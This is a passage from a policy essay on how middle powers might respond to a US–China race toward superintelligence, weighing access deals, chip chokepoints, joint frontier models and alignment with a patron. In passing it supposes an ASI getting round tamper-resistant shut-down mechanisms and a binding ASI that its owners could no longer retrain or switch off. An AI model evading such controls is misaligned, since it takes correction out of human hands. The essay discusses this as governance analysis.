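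Canada and the EU have gone furthest in turning talk of middle-power cooperation into an agreement. In October 2026 a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged them to adopt a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, supports the charter and wants it to include an AI alliance with shared computing centres and open models. He favours slowing the race to superintelligence and thinks middle powers could license and inspect the most powerful systems, but writes that middle powers "obviously cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop".

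At the summit, on 30 October, Canada and the European Union (2026) launched a broader partnership, the "Alliance for the Future", to create "a common prosperity and economic security space". They agreed to build more resilient supply chains and to coordinate foreign policy more closely, including in the G7. They also said they deeply regretted American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Canada is negotiating to become an "associate member" of the EU, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing ‘associate’ EU membership* (2026).

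American pressure can evidently bring middle powers together as well as divide them. Canada and the EU together have about 20% of the world's GDP, just about enough to meet one of the coalition's two thresholds, but only 6% of the world's population. However, they formed their alliance to protect their prosperity and independence, and turning it into a coalition against ASI would require both to risk much of the trade it is meant to secure.

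Governments may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In *The Awareness Gap*, written before the June cut-off, Leicht cites as evidence the American "diffusion framework" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips. It put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers, which threatened their joint projects. Leicht found no meaningful public reaction. In his view, only the United Arab Emirates bargained seriously, and it got the rules changed. He adds that visits from the heads of AI companies made many European officials more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch.

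This evidence is suggestive but limited. The European Commission did publish a statement of concern about the rules. Governments may have stayed quiet because Trump was about to take office and might cancel the rules, as he did in May 2025. They reacted much faster in June 2026, when they lost access to something they were already using. They cannot yet lose access to ASI in this way, because it does not exist.

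### What voters think

The public may be more willing than governments to restrict AI, at least in Britain. In January 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such restrictions. In the survey, 60% supported banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. But people may support a ban in principle without accepting the tariffs that could follow.

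The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a milder question in 25 countries that spring: whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. In the median country 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Pew did not ask about superintelligence, but the differences between countries suggest where a coalition would find it hardest to recruit. About half of Italians and Australians were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% of South Koreans, whose memory chips would be among the coalition's strongest means of pressure.

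## What else could middle powers do, and does it compete with prevention?

Governments that reject the coalition still need a policy in case a superpower builds ASI. They could bargain for access to American AI, strengthen their own defences and industries, build a frontier model together, or side fully with one superpower.

### Trading chips for access

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, expects American companies to build ASI. He thinks the United States might then produce as much as 99% of the world's GDP. If other countries' output stayed constant, the American economy would have to grow about 280-fold to reach that share, which would take eight years even if it doubled every year. Until then, he argues, the United States needs middle powers' help to stay ahead of China, and they should get something in return.

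In the first stage of Davidson's plan, middle powers would demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson thinks access alone might keep them prosperous, because AI creates little value without factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to the owners of these other inputs.

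Middle powers would host secure data centres for AI companies, use AI widely, invest in the companies and support American foreign policy, so that the United States would have a lot to lose if it cut off their access to AI. They would also need an alternative, so if the United States refused them access and China offered it, they would threaten to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China instead.

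That threat is the weakest step in the first stage. Taiwan can hardly offer its best chips to a government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. The Netherlands has more freedom, but the United States could try to use the foreign direct product rule to block its sales. Carrying out the threat would also speed up Chinese AI and give the United States another reason to race.

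Even a successful deal might not last, because a United States with ASI might no longer need allies. Davidson therefore suggests that these allies demand shut-down mechanisms on American data centres, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. If the United States withdrew access, its allies could destroy the data centres.

If chip-makers built such a mechanism into every new chip, the earlier estimates imply that it would cover about two thirds of American AI computing power after one year and almost nine tenths after two. Using it would have much the same effect as if the allies had stopped selling chips on the day of the deal. But tamper-resistant mechanisms are still years away, and an ASI might find a way round them. The United States would also have to give foreign governments the power to switch off some of its most valuable infrastructure, and hackers might learn to use the mechanism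 too.

The second stage begins if the United States seems to be heading for total dominance. Middle powers would first demand a pause. If they didn't get one, they would ask for an ASI designed to refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks the US government might consider this a small sacrifice, because Americans could still become as rich as they liked.

He also explains why it might not. For the promise to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the ASI, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. This would in effect hand military and political power to an AI permanently. To verify that the promise was binding, inspectors would have to check the training run and also judge whether people and other AI systems could together overpower the ASI, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. He has also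 suggested a promise that expires after, say, two years, which would be less drastic but just as hard to check.

The plan also depends on someone knowing how to make an ASI follow a rule reliably even when its owner wants it to break the rule. If developers could do that, one of the main reasons for prevention would already be much weaker. If they could not, the second stage would fail when middle powers needed it most.

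### Resilience and a place in the supply chain

Leicht thinks people who worry about AI safety should stop trying to use middle powers to influence American and Chinese developers, and should instead help middle powers cope with what those developers build. He expects criminals and terrorists to see rich, poorly prepared countries as good targets. A middle power can't do much about the models, but it can pay for technology that guards against misuse. Europe's rearmament gives European countries a budget and a political reason to do so.

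The economic part of his programme is harder. If AI replaces American workers, the American government can tax the AI companies and redistribute the money. In a middle power, the wages of displaced workers would become revenue for companies abroad, so the country needs to own something those companies can't do without.

That could be a chokepoint in chip-making, or the factories, laboratories and industrial data that turn an AI's ideas into products. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns both against assuming that AI will always be available somewhere and against concluding that each country must build its own.

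Brookings thinks middle powers have the best chance of competing for hospitals, power grids, railways and other buyers that care who controls the system. They would have little hope of competing on price, because China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings thinks a serious joint effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

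Governments could make up some of the difference as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to suppliers of suitable AI would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered in the EU's current tender for gigafactories.

The weakest step is keeping these assets. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and Chatham House considers Britain's failure to keep it a major strategic loss. It recommends that governments review foreign takeovers of important AI companies and block some of them.

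A country could also lose its position without selling anything. In October, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra attacked Leicht's more recent proposal to combine European industry with American frontier models, which she expects to make Europe more dependent (*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra, 2026). In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she objects above all to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms for access, including energy and planning incentives for American cloud companies. Her warning is strongest where a foreign supplier can learn from a factory's data and then serve the factory's competitors. It applies less to ASML, whose customers have used its machines for years without learning to build them.

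Leicht's programme would be useful in most futures, including one without ASI. But it would limit the damage from AI that people still control. Better defences against cybercrime, for example, would not protect a country from an ASI that nobody could stop.

### Building a frontier model together

A group of middle powers could build its own frontier model instead of asking others for access to theirs. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, though he describes his figures as educated guesses.

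| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, AI dividends and other payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power and taking over public supercomputers at the start | $25 billion |
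| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to write code until the project has its own | $3 billion |

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Each would have to spend about 0.5% of GDP a year, which is affordable. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security.

His plan copies the American companies as closely as possible. Seven or so well-known researchers would lead the project, and about 3,000 technical staff, many from frontier companies, would bring their former employers' methods with them. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and thinks it will get harder as the companies become more secretive. If all went well, the project might release a frontier model within two years.

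Staying at the frontier would be harder than reaching it. The three million Blackwell-class chips Leicht assumes are equivalent to roughly 7 million H100s. The five largest American developers had 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. If their combined stock has since grown fourfold, the rate at which OpenAI has been growing, they now average almost 5 million each. A company that doubled its stock every year would then have almost 80 million in four years. Falling prices might let the project buy two or three times as many chips as Leicht assumes, but not the roughly ten times as many it would need to match that company.

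*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. It argues that middle powers could pool their computing power, researchers and data under a joint organisation partly modelled on CERN and Airbus. Otherwise, it argues, they have to choose between depending on foreign AI and being weakened by using less of it.

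Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion. These figures are far below Leicht's total because they cover one run and one cluster, and leading companies may undertake several such projects a year. The blueprint also relies on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would be about a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary. According to Brookings, the first gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028.

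The blueprint's case on talent is better. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the case is weaker than it sounds because many of these researchers now live in the United States, and the project would have to persuade them to leave.

Brookings notes that the EU's public commitment to gigafactories has fallen since 2025. Even with the private money the EU hopes for, the €30 billion plan is only 7% of Leicht's total, and the five biggest American spenders lay out that much about every 18 days.

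Abecassis and colleagues think a project that fell short of the frontier would still produce skilled people, data and useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would be nearly worthless, because importing the best American models is cheaper if the United States shares them, and a model several months behind wouldn't make up for their loss if it doesn't. Leicht's argument leaves out short or partial cut-offs. In June 2026, a European model half a year behind could have replaced the best American models reasonably well for much ordinary office work, but not for finding flaws in software before attackers did.

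The weakest step is buying the chips. The project would depend on Nvidia, and the American government could block the sales as soon as the project looked likely to succeed. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold chip-making machines, materials and perhaps memory if the United States blocked the sales. He calls this a highly risky bet and does not expect governments to fund the project. In a reply, *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's honesty about the cost but worries that his essay is inadvertently a case for doing nothing.

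### Siding fully with one superpower

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats full alignment as a policy a country can choose from a position of strength. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, which bargained while the United States still wanted what the Emirates had to offer. Chatham House advises aligned countries to put their rights in writing, including what access they will get, who controls their data and when either side may suspend the deal. It also advises them to employ people who can run and test foreign AI, and to keep the option of leaving.

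Aligning with a superpower gives a middle power quick access to AI, but the country may have to accept that superpower's rules and values and give up the rival's technology and markets. It may also become a wartime target, as the Gulf states did.

The weakest step is relying on the patron to keep its promises. Written terms might help in an ordinary dispute, but the Vassal's Wager still applies once the patron has ASI and no longer needs the ally. The American order of June 2026 made no exception for close partners.

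Japan follows a less extreme strategy, which Chatham House calls hedging. It uses American chips and models but also pays for Japanese-language models and works with domestic firms, so it would have a fallback. Hedging takes a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious. It suits countries that face no immediate threat to their existence.

### Which strategy suits which future?

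Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, Winter-Levy and two co-authors think a middle power's choice should depend on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

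In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The leading companies stop others from copying their models, the American lead over China grows, and the United States has the means and a motive to restrict access. A country then needs something the Americans can't easily replace. The table applies the same two variables to the other strategies and to prevention.

| Future | Most promising alternative | Prospects for prevention |
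|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, large gap | Trade chokepoints for access, or align if the country has none | Most needed, with the least time to act |
| Fast progress, small gap | Adopt cheap systems quickly and prepare for misuse | Still needed, but many developers would have to stop |
| Slow progress, large gap | Negotiate long-term access, or build a model together | Best, because export controls and treaties have years to work |
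| Slow progress, small gap | Adopt AI wherever it pays | Least urgent, though inspection methods are still worth preparing |

A joint model would be most valuable in the first of these futures, where access is least secure, but the frontier would then be moving too fast for the project to catch up easily. Prevention, too, would be most valuable when progress is fast and it is hardest to achieve. Both would be easier if progress were slow, but governments would then feel less need for them.

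A small gap would reduce the danger that one country dominates the rest, but not the danger of losing control of AI. It could make loss of control more likely, because more companies would be able to build something dangerous. It also would not necessarily make AI cheap for everyone. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a future called "Brent Crude AI", in which models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil but only huge companies can afford to produce them. A few suppliers could then restrict access or charge high prices.

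Progress is now fast and the gap is moderate, though another cut-off like June's would widen it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors point out that the world may move from one of their scenarios to another. Governments therefore have good reason to prefer steps that help in several of them.

### What helps both prevention and its rivals

Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that chokepoints help middle powers in almost every future, and most in those where AI threatens them most. The Netherlands would need ASML either to embargo American chip factories or to bargain for access to American models. Blocking foreign takeovers and funding research to stay ahead of imitators would therefore serve both aims.

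Technical expertise is just as useful, because a government that can test frontier models can tell whether a supplier is giving it a weaker version and recognise when a developer is approaching a red line. Hosting foreign data centres could also help, since inspectors could enter them and the host could switch them off. Chips are scarce, so many of those installed in Europe would otherwise have gone to the United States. But if hosting gives a company electricity it could not have found elsewhere, it also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

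Joint planning would help middle powers resist pressure, whatever their goal. Brookings expects the United States to oppose even a modest middle-power AI project, perhaps by threatening to restrict chips or military cooperation, and recommends shared stockpiles and several suppliers. A coalition trying to prevent superintelligence would need the same things if it were embargoed. But even planning may draw American objections. Reuters reported in August that the United States had drafted a letter telling 35 governments that Pax Silica, the supply-chain group it leads, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

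Davidson's shut-down mechanisms would be at least as useful for prevention as for protecting access. Allies could agree to use them if the United States crossed a red line. Using them would be faster than an embargo and safer than a missile strike.

Leicht also agrees with supporters of prevention more than his criticism of the coalition suggests. He thinks a ban on superintelligence is too vague to enforce, but sees more promise in banning closed loops in which AI systems improve themselves, because governments could hardly monitor such loops.

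### Where they conflict

A country that trades its chip leverage for access can't also use it to stop AI, because joining an embargo would break the deal. The country could demand inspections as well as access, but the United States would give up much less by granting access, so American negotiators would probably offer only that. Leicht's coercion shield has the same drawback, because it would use the threat of an embargo to keep chips flowing into another frontier project.

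Access also makes an embargo harder to endure. In the earlier example, a moderately worried member valued staying in the coalition at 15% of one year's GDP, and leaving would save it 12% in tariffs. Suppose the superpower also cut off AI services worth 1% of GDP a year for four years. Leaving would then save the member 16%, which is more than it valued staying, so the superpower would not need to offer a bribe. Widespread use also makes AI companies more dependent on foreign customers, but those customers may need the AI more than the superpower needs their money.

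A joint frontier model conflicts with prevention more directly, because middle powers would be joining the race. They would have less claim to be neutral, and both superpowers would have another rival. Some people nonetheless support both ideas, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and a month later was among the researchers who published the Oxford Martin blueprint. The two positions are compatible if the joint project stops well short of ASI and gives its members more say over the rules. But the project would conflict with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, since a gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's training cap in about three hours.

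Fully aligning with one superpower rules out more ways to prevent superintelligence than any of the other strategies. An aligned country could share safety research or help design inspections, but it could not credibly threaten its patron with sanctions. It might join a coalition against the other superpower, which would increase that superpower's fear of losing and make a balanced agreement less likely.

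Davidson thinks stronger middle powers could press the superpowers to slow down, but he also warns that a world with more independent powers could be more prone to war and racing. So whether his plan helps prevention would depend on what middle powers did with their added strength.

### Could warning governments speed up the race?

All these strategies work better if governments take superintelligence seriously, but Davidson worries that alerting them could lead someone to build it sooner. A government that hears ASI would bring a decisive strategic advantage may want that advantage for itself. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one.

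The direct effect of middle powers' money would probably be small. Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year, 18% of what the five big American companies may spend in 2026. If it raised the world's additions to AI computing capacity by the same percentage, it would bring growth forward by

ln(1.18) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.18 years,

or about two months. Even that is probably too high, because chip factories are already full and much of the money would only raise prices. The superpowers' reaction could matter more, especially if the United States came to fear that its allies might sell their chips to China.

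One reply is that governments will notice the problem anyway, and that noticing late would be worse. Leicht warns that if middle powers keep underestimating AI, global instability could follow. A government that first understands the problem during an economic collapse may panic, grab whatever access it can or try to halt AI development without a plan. Understanding it earlier would give the government time to train inspectors and talk to its neighbours.

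This is a good argument for telling governments soon, but it doesn't show that they will respond with restraint. Their response depends partly on which danger they hear about. Governments that mainly fear falling behind have a reason to buy access or build their own AI, while owning an ASI is much less attractive to those that mainly fear nobody will be able to control it. The same warning about how fast AI is improving can therefore be used to support different policies, access or prevention.
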